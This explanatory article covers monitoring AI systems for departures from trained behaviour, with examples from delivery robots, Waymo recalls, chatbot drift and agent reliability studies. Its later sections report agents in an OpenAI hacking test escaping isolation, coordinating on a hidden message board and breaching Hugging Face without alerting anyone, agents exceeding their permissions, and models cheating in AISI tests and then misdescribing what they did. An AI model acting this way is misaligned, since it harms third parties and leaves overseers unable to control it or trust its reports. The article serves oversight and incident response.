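# Whom to notify and how to respond when an AI system departs from its trained behaviour

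## What is a trained profile, and what can be done when a system departs from it?

Monitoring an AI system's behaviour means comparing what the system does now with a record of what it did when its developers trained and approved it. Software updates, worn sensors, new surroundings and continued learning can all change a system's behaviour after approval, sometimes without anyone intending it. When the comparison shows such a change, someone has to decide whether to tell the person or body in charge, stop the system, or make it pass a check before it may act again.

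Suppose a courier company runs a robot that delivers parcels along pavements. During its first weeks, software logs the robot's position, speed and braking, and the log shows that it takes corners at about 4 km/h. This record of normal behaviour is the *trained profile*. (A developer can also fix a profile at approval.) After a software update from the manufacturer, the robot begins to take corners at 6 km/h. This is a *departure* because it differs from the profile by more than the margin the company set, even though parcels arrive sooner and nobody gets hurt. The *monitor*, which may be software, people or both, compares the robot's behaviour with the profile and raises the alarm.

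In this example, the AI system is the steering software, and the wheeled robot is the *controlled object*, the thing the system acts on or through. In other cases the controlled object might be a car, a trading account or a computer network. The *supervising authority* is whoever should be told of the departure. It could be a dispatcher on duty, an outside firm under contract, the manufacturer or a public regulator. A dispatcher who learns of the faster cornering can *halt* the robot, which ends the software's power to act, or restrict it, for example by capping its speed at 3 km/h. A robot halted halfway over a crossing is itself a hazard, but at the kerb it is in a *safe state*, a condition in which people can leave it without creating a new danger. Before the robot delivers again, the company may require *re-verification*, a fresh check that the system must pass before it may act, either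 after a departure or at every start.

Under the EU's AI Act, the manufacturer that develops the robot's AI and sells it under its own name is the *provider*, the courier company that uses it is the *deployer*, and the national body that enforces the rules is the *market surveillance authority*. Faster cornering would not by itself be a *serious incident*, which the Act defines as an incident or malfunction that leads to any of the grave harms it lists.

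### Three responses in one patent application

*Method and system for behavior control of AI-based systems* (Steiner and Unbehaun, 2018), a US patent application filed in June 2017, includes all three responses. Steiner and Unbehaun proposed building a profile from data that an outsider can gather, such as a robot's speed and direction, and treating a difference of more than 20% as substantial unless someone has defined another limit. The application also covers trading platforms and chatbots, which a monitor could watch by enclosing the system in a "shell" through which all its communication must pass. In one variant, which closely fits the courier's problem, the monitor compares a system with its own record from before an update to expose bugs or malware that came with the new software.

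When the difference is substantial, the inventors' basic method only informs a supervising authority. Under a further claim, the information about the departure may go to the authority or be used to stop the controlled object, or the system must undergo a check at each start before it can command anything.

These responses are very different. Informing somebody leaves the robot in motion until that person acts. Stopping the robot immediately removes the danger of fast corners, but also stops the deliveries. The start-up check is hardly a response to a departure, since it takes place every morning whether or not anything has changed, and a fault that appears at noon goes unchecked until the next start. A courier company could sensibly use all three, but Steiner and Unbehaun join them with "or" and give no rule for choosing among them. They also set no deadline, do not specify what the start-up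 check should test, and do not address cases where stopping is itself dangerous.

The paper is just as brief about the authority. It describes the authority as possibly a third party bound to the system by contract, and in places calls it independent. It does not say who signs that contract, who pays, or whether the third party may order a halt against the operator's wishes. The authority is expected to prevent dangerous actions by "reasonable actions", which leaves nearly everything to the contract.

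The document is a published patent application, so its legal standing is modest. The US patent office (USPTO) gives the code A1 to applications it publishes before any grant; a patent granted after such a publication would carry the code B2. Publication in January 2018 shows that two inventors had put the idea on record by then, but not that an examiner accepted their claims or that any manufacturer built the system. The application is also not a standard, though standards bodies have separately taken up related questions. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, a listing by the Senegalese standards association (ASN), describes a framework for observing a system's state, transferring control of it, and coping with uncertainty during the transfer. A later European application, *Behavior modeling, verification, and autonomous actions and triggers* (2023), has a priority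 date of August 2020 and concerns modelling, predicting and verifying the behaviour of machine learning models.

A monitor that needs weeks of normal behaviour to learn a profile has little to compare a new system with. This weakness was already visible when Steiner and Unbehaun made their provisional filing. Microsoft had launched a chatbot, Tay, on Twitter in March 2016. Dhar recounts in *How can we control intelligent systems no one fully understands?* that exchanges with users made the bot "Hitler-loving" within 24 hours, and Microsoft unplugged it. Such a monitor would have had almost nothing to compare Tay with. As a partial remedy, the inventors offer fixed "boundaries" that the system must also respect during the learning phase, such as a speed limit or a ban on crossing a double line. These boundaries work from the first minute, but only against misbehaviour that somebody anticipated.

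### Departure, malfunction, harmful incident and breach of law

Faster cornering is a departure, but it may be only that. People often use three other words instead of "departure", and each implies a different standard for the same behaviour.

| Term | Yardstick | The delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Departure | The trained profile | It corners at 6 km/h where the profile has 4 km/h |
| Malfunction | What the designers require the system to do | A worn wheel sensor makes it misjudge its speed |
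| Harmful incident | The effect on people, property or surroundings | It knocks a pedestrian over |
| Breach of law | The rules that apply where it operates | It exceeds the town's speed limit for pavement robots |

All four rows of the table can apply to a single event, as when the worn sensor causes the fast corner and the fast corner causes the collision in a street with a speed limit. Cases where only some of the rows apply are more useful for deciding what a monitor can and cannot do.

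A harmless departure appeared in OpenAI's language models after the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. A safety researcher asked for "goblin" and "gremlin" to be included in an analysis of the chatbot's verbal habits, and the company found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, according to Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings*. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal, the score used in training to mark which answers are good. The signal was meant for a "Nerdy" personality setting and had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the setting produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, and that a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other settings.

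The mentions of goblins harmed nobody, and OpenAI called a single one harmless. The cause still deserved attention, because a reward signal that teaches a model an unwanted turn of phrase could in another case teach it an unwanted action. Whether behaviour counts as a departure also depends on the record used for comparison. The goblins were a clear departure from earlier models, but they would have counted as normal against a profile recorded from GPT-5.1 after its release.

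Harm without any departure is the more worrying case. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety by researchers at Xspark AI and several universities, says that a stable controller "may faithfully execute an unsafe objective". Suppose the courier's robot was rewarded in training only for fast delivery, and learnt as a result to pass within a hand's breadth of pedestrians. It was already doing this throughout the weeks in which the company recorded its profile, so when it knocks somebody down it is behaving as trained, and the monitor detects no departure.

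Safety engineers therefore begin from requirements rather than from the system's past behaviour. *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour*, the University of York's guidance on assuring autonomous systems, says that deviations may come from random failures, such as a component that degrades in use, or from systematic ones, such as a design error. A degrading component will probably show up as a departure from the profile, since the robot once behaved better. A design error present at approval is part of the profile, so an operator who wants to catch it has to compare behaviour with a written requirement ("keep one metre from pedestrians") as well as with the past.

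An AI system can break the law without injuring anyone. In late 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles because of how they behaved near school buses. Cars that had stopped for a bus with flashing red lights would drive on before the lights went off or the stop arm folded back, Waymo reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, points out that a driver who fails to remain stopped for such a bus violates Texas law; the violation does not depend on a child being in the road.

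The cars' behaviour around school buses may also have been a departure. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covers software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to, but not including, that of 5 November. Those dates suggest, but do not prove, that an update introduced the behaviour. If it did, a monitor with a profile from July might have caught the change, provided the profile included encounters with school buses. A monitor that compared each car with the rest of the fleet in September would have been much less likely to catch it, because the other cars were running the same software.

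### From detection to return

The response to a departure has six stages: detection, notice, halt, investigation, correction and return. The order can change. In a fast physical emergency, the halt comes before the notice because people react too slowly to prevent many collisions and falls, and the machine's automatic protection has to act alone.

Most decisions about detection should be made before anything goes wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for five things to be stated for each monitored condition: the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and the authority that must confirm or resolve the event. Of these, the patent application supplies a signal, a threshold and an unnamed authority, but no settled response or deadline. The courier company would have to set those itself. For example, it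 might decide that cornering 20% above the profile triggers a message to the dispatcher within a minute, and that cornering 50% above it triggers an automatic speed cap. When an alarm comes, someone must also judge whether it is real, because a monitor can use stale data or a badly chosen threshold.

*Notice* requires deciding whom to tell, how urgently, and what the message must contain. For a handover to a human, the survey's list includes the current state, the hazard, the task in progress, the system's limits, the available actions and the time left to respond. The message "Anomaly detected" provides almost none of this. A dispatcher can use a message that the robot has cornered at 6 km/h since this morning's update, has two parcels aboard and will reach a busy crossing in four minutes.

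At the *halt* stage, the authority decides how much of the system's power to remove and what safe state to bring the controlled object into. Unplugging a chatbot like Tay puts nobody in physical danger, but a robot that is balancing, supporting a person or holding something hazardous may do more damage by stopping than by carrying on for a few seconds, and may need to set down its load or retreat first. A halt can also be partial. The school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stop operating around schools during pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The request would have let the cars drive for the rest of the day.

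*Investigation* begins with preserving evidence, because a hurried repair can erase the state that caused the problem. Investigators need to know which software version was running, what the system observed, what it proposed to do and who authorised it. They must then decide how far the fault extends. A worn sensor affects one robot, but a faulty update affects every robot that received it, so the halt may have to widen. Steiner and Unbehaun suggested that the authority might run the algorithm "in reverse" to discover which features drive its choices, but they did not develop the idea. The component that made the last visible error is often not the only cause, and poor integration, inadequate supervision or a management decision may have contributed.

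For *correction*, the organisation can repair the system, change the procedure around it, or accept the new behaviour. If the robot's 6 km/h corners prove safe and lawful, for example, the company can accept them and amend the profile, provided that someone with the authority to do so makes and records the decision. A repair has to reach every place where the fault has spread. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes retiring the "Nerdy" personality, removing the reward signal and filtering creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and employees noticed the same frequent mentions of goblins when they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

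*Return* calls for a separate decision, because installing a correction does not prove that it works. On 5 November 2025 Waymo wrote to assure the Austin school district about its software updates. The district later counted 19 incidents of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, five of them after that letter, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The recall followed on 10 December, and the NTSB has since investigated the earlier incidents along with another on 12 January 2026. The count is the district's own, but five incidents after an assurance show why whoever authorises a return should ask for a demonstration that the correction works in the conditions where the system failed.

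According to the survey, a system should resume only after someone has resolved the original condition and renewed its authority to act. A minor change may need only targeted tests of the functions it affects, while a change to core behaviour may require re-evaluating the whole system. Passing these tests at start-up is not enough, because a sensor can fail or a street can fill with people an hour later. The courier company must also decide which profile its monitor will use. If it keeps the old profile after a legitimate change, the monitor will raise an alarm at every corner. If it lets the monitor learn a new profile while the fault is still present, the alarms will stop even though the fault remains.

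## When is a departure large enough to report?

Once a company has chosen a profile for its monitor, it must decide how far behaviour may stray from that profile before the monitor alerts anyone. Steiner and Unbehaun suggest a default limit of 20%, but this leaves many questions unanswered.

### The patent application's procedure

The monitor starts with an empty profile and fills it during a learning phase. The profile counts as fully trained, and learning ends, once no behaviour the monitor captures is more than 20% new. From then on, the monitor compares new behaviour with the profile and reports any difference above the same 20% threshold to the supervising authority.

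This rule can end the learning phase too early. If a robot spends its first two weeks on the same four streets in dry weather, it soon stops producing new behaviour, so its profile counts as complete before it has worked in rain or on a market day. The first wet morning may then set off an alarm.

The application also does not specify what the 20% is a percentage of. If the profile for cornering speed is 4 km/h, the alarm sounds above 4.8 km/h. But braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a robot that is 20% faster needs about 44% more room to brake. The rule makes no sense for compass direction, since 20% of a heading of 10 degrees is 2 degrees, while 20% of a heading of 350 degrees is 70 degrees. And if the robot never drove onto the road while the monitor was learning, a single excursion is an infinite percentage increase. The company has to set a separate limit for each quantity,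 and could sensibly start from the harm it wants to avoid, such as failing to stop for a child at a corner.

A different problem is that the monitor can miss slow change. In one variant, it uses behaviour that matches the profile for further training, so the standard for acceptable behaviour changes over time. Suppose a worn part makes the robot corner 5% faster each week, and each week's behaviour becomes the new standard. After nine weeks the robot corners at 6.2 km/h, 55% above its original speed, but the monitor has raised no alarm because no week differed from the last by more than 5%. If the company had kept a copy of the original profile and compared new behaviour with it, the monitor would have raised an alarm in the fourth week. Steiner and Unbehaun mention comparing a system with its own older records, but their basic procedure doesn't require anyone to keep them.

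In the second, more mathematical method in their application, the monitor pairs two measurements, such as position and speed, and plots each pair as a point. A robot on a regular round traces roughly the same loop every day, and a departure occurs when the path leaves a band around that loop. Someone still has to choose the band's width. The method also needs a repeating pattern, like that of a factory arm, which many software systems lack.

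### Ways to measure a departure

One approach is to compare a whole collection of recent behaviour with the collection in the profile. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, did this for language models that companies rent out over the internet. A language model gives every possible next word or word fragment (a *token*) a probability. The researchers sent the prompt "x" again and again, recorded the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest first tokens, and averaged them for each token. They then compared two periods:

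S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Here a₁ is the first token's average score in the earlier period, b₁ is its average score in the later period, and n is the number of tokens. S is the average amount by which the tokens' scores changed, regardless of direction.

S is rarely exactly zero, because the same model gives slightly different values from one request to the next. To allow for this, the researchers pool the measurements from both periods, shuffle them into two random groups many times, and calculate S for each shuffle. If the real S is larger than almost all the shuffled values, the periods probably differ. The threshold therefore comes from the system's own ordinary variation, which is a better basis than a round number. The courier company could apply the same test to the share of corners its robot takes in each speed band.

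An average over many actions is a poor way to detect a single dangerous one. If the robot crosses at a red light once in 10,000 crossings, S will hardly change. For such cases the company needs limits on single actions, such as "never enter the carriageway". Onnes (2022) explains in *Monitoring AI systems* that people have to supply these limits because an unlikely output is not necessarily wrong, and statistics about normal behaviour cannot determine what a system ought to do.

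A limit can also apply to the order of actions, but it is easy to make such a limit too strict. *TraceAegis* (2025) gives the example of an AI agent guiding a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, which can properly consult orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. The method therefore looks for shorter sequences that stay stable across normal runs and checks new runs against those.

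Slow drift calls for a cumulative test, which adds up evidence that is too weak to justify an alarm on any one day. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a system that sends a fixed set of prompts to a language model and accumulates the evidence of change in scores called e-values. A simple version for the robot would work like this. In the frozen profile, the robot takes half its corners above 4 km/h. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1, multiplies it by 1.2 after each corner above 4 km/h, and multiplies it by 0.8 after each corner below. If the robot has not changed, the score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often the company looks at it. If wear pushes every corner to 4.1 km/h, the score passes 100 after 26 corners. (The 1% assumes that each corner is an independent trial, which a run of downhill streets would upset.)

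These methods suit different time scales, so a monitor can combine them. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) proposes checking whether a model is within fixed bounds now, whether it has recently shown faults such as oscillation, and whether a trend will soon take it past a bound. The paper reports test results only for the first kind of check.

### Three causes that look alike

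A departure shows the company that two sets of measurements differ, but not why. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that takes 220 milliseconds to respond when its documented limit is 200. The model may have drifted, other programs may be competing for the same computer, or someone may have tampered with the agent.

A changed environment can alter results even if the system stays the same. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a failure rate as the total probability of the inputs on which a system goes wrong. Suppose a robot misjudges 1 wet corner in 100 and 1 dry corner in 1,000. When 10% of corners are wet, it misjudges 19 in every 10,000. When autumn comes and half are wet, it misjudges 55, almost three times as many.

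Changes to AI systems are common, and users may not hear about them. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 rented language-model services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and identified 36 likely changes, at six of the providers. Their test does not distinguish a retrained model from new hardware or new server software. They also cite three incidents in 2025 in which the version of the chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot follows). At the time, two of the incidents were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update. The software around a model can also affect how the system behaves. According to *Known By Their Actions* (2026), a web-browsing agent's pattern of clicks and keypresses reflects both the model and the program that connects it to the browser.

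The monitor may also be at fault. It can stop running, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* says developers should specify in advance what happens when the monitor fails. Differences in measuring conditions can also look like drift. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tested an unmodified model on different server instances, and its score varied by up to about 3 percentage points.

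Simple checks can often separate the causes:

| What changed | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Autumn rain | Replay recorded summer conditions in a simulator; the software responds as it did in summer |
| System | A software update | Replay the same conditions; the software responds differently |
| Monitor | A speed sensor that reads too high | Measure the robot with a second instrument; the readings disagree |

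All three deserve a report to somebody. Wet corners are dangerous whether or not the software has changed, and a broken monitor means nobody is watching the robot.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an operator's AI system completes 100,000 runs a day, of which 10 are dangerous. The monitor catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or about 1,000 runs. The operator therefore receives about 1,009 alarms a day, and only 9 of them are true. If each alarm takes five minutes to examine, the operator needs about 84 hours of staff time every day.

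With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the monitor raises about 10 false alarms alongside the 9 true ones, so nearly half of its alarms are true. Staff can examine all 19 in just over an hour and a half.

The difficulty arises because real danger is rare, and computer security teams have faced it for decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, traces the formal statement of this "base-rate fallacy" to Axelsson. It also cites measurements from one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack, a far smaller share than the 9 in 1,009 in the example.

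Monitors of AI systems also produce many false alarms in tests. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors were for safe runs. Kaakai and Raffi's monitor flags blurred or badly lit photographs of car-part welds. In its factory trial, an independent laboratory tested it on 11,000 images. It caught 90% to 100% of the bad images, depending on the defect, but between a fifth and a third of its alarms were false. The share of false alarms could rise sharply in ordinary use if bad cases are rarer there than in the test data.

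False alarms also affect how people respond to true ones. *Veritas-RPM* (2026), a paper on monitoring patients at home, reports that 59.7% of alerts were false in one study of implanted devices. It also cites evidence that clinicians respond more slowly to genuine events when many of their alerts require no action.

The operator can reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more unsafe runs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk as the chance of an alarm at any step of a safe run, and the missed-alarm risk as the chance of no alarm during an unsafe run. Longer runs have more steps at which a false alarm can occur. If a monitor has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each step, and the steps are independent, it has nearly a 10% chance of raising one during a safe run of 100 steps. An operator buying a monitor should therefore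 ask whether its advertised false-alarm rate is per step or per run.

### Logging, telling the operator and telling the regulator

An operator does not have to send every alarm to the same person. In the example above, the monitor could log all 1,009 alarms and pass them to a second check that also catches nine in ten dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. If the two checks make independent mistakes, the operator receives about 10 false alarms and 8 true ones. The second check misses about one dangerous run that the first caught, but that run is still in the log. Independence is hard to achieve, because two checks that read the same faulty sensor will make the same mistake.

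Some alarms should skip the second check. If the robot drives onto a road, the dispatcher needs to know at once, and a false alarm does little harm by comparison. Halting the robot by mistake is more disruptive than sending a mistaken message, so an automatic halt may need a higher threshold. Severity and urgency should therefore help determine how far to escalate an alarm, along with the size of the departure. Few departures need to be reported to a regulator, since reporting laws generally apply only when there is harm or serious risk.

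Small events that stay in the log can still matter together. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, published in July 2026, lists repeated replanning, rising uncertainty and frequent activation of safety filters as signs that a robot's safety margin is shrinking, even if no single event amounts to a failure. The survey's five items for each monitored condition give a company a practical way to write down its tiers. For the courier's robot, with invented limits, they might look like this:

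| | Log | Tell the dispatcher | Tell the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Cornering has not drifted since approval | The robot can stop for a pedestrian at a corner | The robot injures nobody |
| Signal and update rate | Average corner speed, daily | Speed at every corner | Contact sensor and staff reports, as they arrive |
| Threshold | 5% above the frozen profile | 4.8 km/h | An injury that the law makes reportable |
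| Response and deadline | Engineer reviews the log within a week | Message within one minute | Report within the legal time limit |
| Responsible authority | Maintenance engineer | Dispatcher on duty | A named manager, who files the report |

The deadline is the easiest item to get wrong. As noted in the survey, detecting a departure is useless if the response comes too late to intervene safely. A message that takes a minute to arrive is fast enough for a robot that corners slightly too fast, but not for one that is about to hit somebody.

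### Do language-model agents have a usable profile?

A language-model agent works through a task by calling tools, such as an email account or a database. It may take different steps each time it receives the same request, so its normal behaviour is much harder to profile than cornering speeds.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) illustrates the problem with repeated runs of an agent based on the Sonnet model. The agent's results varied between runs on 25.3% of 87 tasks. In a separate campaign using the same configuration on 50 of those tasks, they varied on 46.0%. The choice of tasks may explain part of the gap, but an operator who saw only the two percentages could easily conclude that someone had changed the agent. Of 24 tasks that the agent completed at least once, it completed only 12 every time.

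Some agent designs make the next action easier to predict than others. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports prediction accuracy of 82% for Agentless, a coding agent with a fixed sequence of steps, and 50% for an open-ended agent based on Claude 3.5. A monitor that treated every unpredicted action as a departure would flag half of the open-ended agent's actions.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. They measure consistency in several ways, including whether repeated runs reach the same result, use the same mix of actions, and take those actions in the same order. An agent that always fails a task counts as perfectly consistent in its results, so consistency does not prove good behaviour.

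The rate at which an agent oversteps its permissions can be steady over many runs, even though individual runs vary. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built 648 tasks that an agent could complete within its permissions but that also offered a shortcut outside them. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for extra material. They collected 25,207 runs from 13 models and used fixed rules to identify forbidden tool calls. The most capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, and every model's rate had a standard deviation of less than 2 percentage points between repeated runs. An operator who gave the same tasks to the same agent a month later could probably detect a rise of 10 percentage points.

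Every task contained a temptation, so these percentages do not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. They measure breaches of a limit, which the researchers call drift, rather than departures from a trained profile. An agent that has always searched the manager's mailbox does not depart from its profile by doing so, and only a rule will catch it.

Agents can also change during a single job. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that models from ten organisations lost some of their usual helpful-assistant manner in long coding sessions, although the main comparison rests on one representative session. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents in a simulated stock-trading task had to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits. Recent models kept to that goal under pressure, but often abandoned it when given a history in which a weaker agent had already strayed from it. A profile that covers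 only fresh sessions would miss both effects. *Agent Drift* (2026) estimates that drift begins after a median of 73 interactions, but that figure comes from 847 simulated workflows and should not be used to schedule inspections.

Kaplan's study comes closest to showing how precise a behavioural profile can be, though it tested two small chat models, not agents. He first compared each version of a model with itself to see how much the readings varied when nothing had changed. He then trained the models on medical advice, some of it deliberately harmful, and asked them, for example, whether they would seek more power than a task required. On questions about seeking power and accepting human oversight, the test could reliably detect changes of roughly 3 to 11 percentage points.

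The size of the departure depended heavily on whether the model reasoned before answering. When three-quarters of the training answers were harmful, one model's score on the self-interest questions hardly changed with reasoning on. With reasoning off, the same model gave the acceptable answer 30 points less often than a version trained only on correct advice. An operator who records a profile with reasoning on, then switches reasoning off to save money, has no valid profile for the system in use.

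A single overall score can also hide drift. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the average across seven types of behaviour did not change, although two of them shifted clearly. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping the measures separate and setting the minimum acceptable result for each before testing. *AgentAssay* (2026) reduces an agent's runs to 14 numbers, including how often it uses each tool. Its distance measure gives more weight to changes in features that normally vary little, which suits an agent that varies much more in some respects than in others.

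For an open-ended agent, a usable profile is a set of rates on fixed test tasks, recorded with the model, settings and surrounding software that the operator uses. The operator can repeat those tasks every night and look for changes larger than the usual variation. These tests will not protect the operator against rare dangerous actions. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misbehaviour rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version of a model. For an action such as deleting a customer database, the operator needs a fixed prohibition and an alarm at the first attempt.

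## Who notices a departure first?

A monitor is only one of the ways a departure can come to light. The system may report itself, the manufacturer's engineers may spot something odd in the logs, the operator's staff may see the machine misbehave, or somebody may get hurt and complain. For the courier's robot, the possible sources of an alarm compare like this:

| Source | What it can detect | How soon | Why no report may follow |
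|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's own software | Its inputs, its actions and its own error messages | Almost at once | It has no channel for reports, or its training rewarded deliveries and nothing else |
| A separate monitor | Only the signals connected to it | Seconds, or weeks for slow drift | Staff tired of false alarms have muted it |
| The manufacturer's staff | Logs from every robot, and each change to the software | Hours to weeks | A report may delay a release or invite legal claims |
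| The courier company's staff | The robot at work in its own streets | Minutes, if someone is watching | Halting the robot costs deliveries, and the company may get the blame |
| The pedestrian it hits | The injury | At once, but after the harm | The pedestrian may not know whose robot it was |

People who work directly with an AI system usually notice single events, while people further away notice patterns. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into layers on roughly these lines. A radiologist can correct an error in one patient's AI-generated report before it does harm. A developer who watches results over days or weeks can see that the model has drifted, and a hospital compliance officer can use patients' reports to demand retraining. The radiologist responds fastest but may mistake the first sign of drift for an isolated error.

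Automation can also make the deployer's staff worse at noticing departures. The University of York's *2.6 Handling change during operation*, which gives guidance for health care, warns that clinicians who no longer take part in a task may lose track of what is happening. It recommends teaching them the AI's weaknesses so that they can recognise anomalous behaviour, and deciding in advance how often they should check on it.

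### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a victim noticed an AI system's misconduct before its developer, OpenAI, did, although OpenAI had received several warnings. The company was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. It had switched off some safeguards for the tests and meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

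*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They concluded that most of the agents wanted clues about how the test was scored, often because their own task was impossible.

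OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, dates the first warning to around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. The alert may have seemed tolerable because a test of hacking skill produces suspicious activity by design.

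On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked out an internal server, another alert led responders to find that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline and resumed testing on a rebuilt one on 7 July. During the repairs of 5 and 6 July, about 40 days after the internal team's observation, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response still did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. The failure to act was probably more serious, since someone had noticed the trouble each time.

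The agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. The attack was already fading by then, since many of the agents had stopped running early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from.

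Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity in its research systems that had no apparent connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders investigating the activity found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

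Perez writes that OpenAI traced the attack to its agents four days later, which is correct counting from Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI traced it seven days after the lock-out and 55 days after the internal team's first observation.

Hugging Face had evidence of the damage, and OpenAI had the agents' messages and reasoning. Neither company could explain the incident until they shared this information. Luck also helped, because the alert of 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which played no part in the Hugging Face breach. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems that day, the company might have taken longer to find the connection.

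A profile of the model's trained behaviour might not have helped much. Agents had been using improvised message boards in training since May, and OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs behind the main model. A profile recorded late in that run would have included some of the misconduct, but a fixed rule such as "no contact with outside servers" would still have applied.

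OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This monitoring examines the models' written reasoning as well as their actions. At the time, OpenAI used it mainly on models for internal coding rather than on research tests. The estimate is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made it after the breach, when it already knew what to look for.

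### Can a system be trusted to report itself?

The agents had the evidence before anyone else, and many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. None of them tried to alert a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so.

The investigators used an AI model to analyse the transcripts, and it identified a few reasons why agents did not report problems to a human. One agent reasoned that reporting some exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no way to reach anyone and did not look for one. Some treated the message board as the authority, including an agent that found a private key and called on the other agents for urgent containment. A developer could give agents a reporting tool, which would help those that saw no way to reach a human, but not those that did not regard reporting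 as part of their job.

Asking a system directly is not reliable either. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, describes tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer network while obeying rules about which systems they could attack. Nobody prompted them to cheat. A separate AI monitor read each model's reasoning and actions and marked any step that broke the rules. AISI checked this monitor against examples of cheating that people had identified, and treats the resulting cheating rates as minimums because the monitor can miss cases.

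The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models did so at least some of the time, with a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When AISI asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said the rules allowed it.

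AISI accepts that this last group may have misunderstood the rules. But a model that thinks a forbidden action is allowed will leave it out of even an honest report, so the operator still won't learn of it that way. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

Training might make self-reports more reliable, depending on what the developer rewards. If a model loses its reward for a task whenever it admits to a shortcut, training will teach it to conceal shortcuts. The developer could instead score the report separately, for accuracy alone, so that admitting a shortcut doesn't lower the model's reward. As one of its responses to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI plans to train models to be more honest about their actions, but this has not yet been shown to work.

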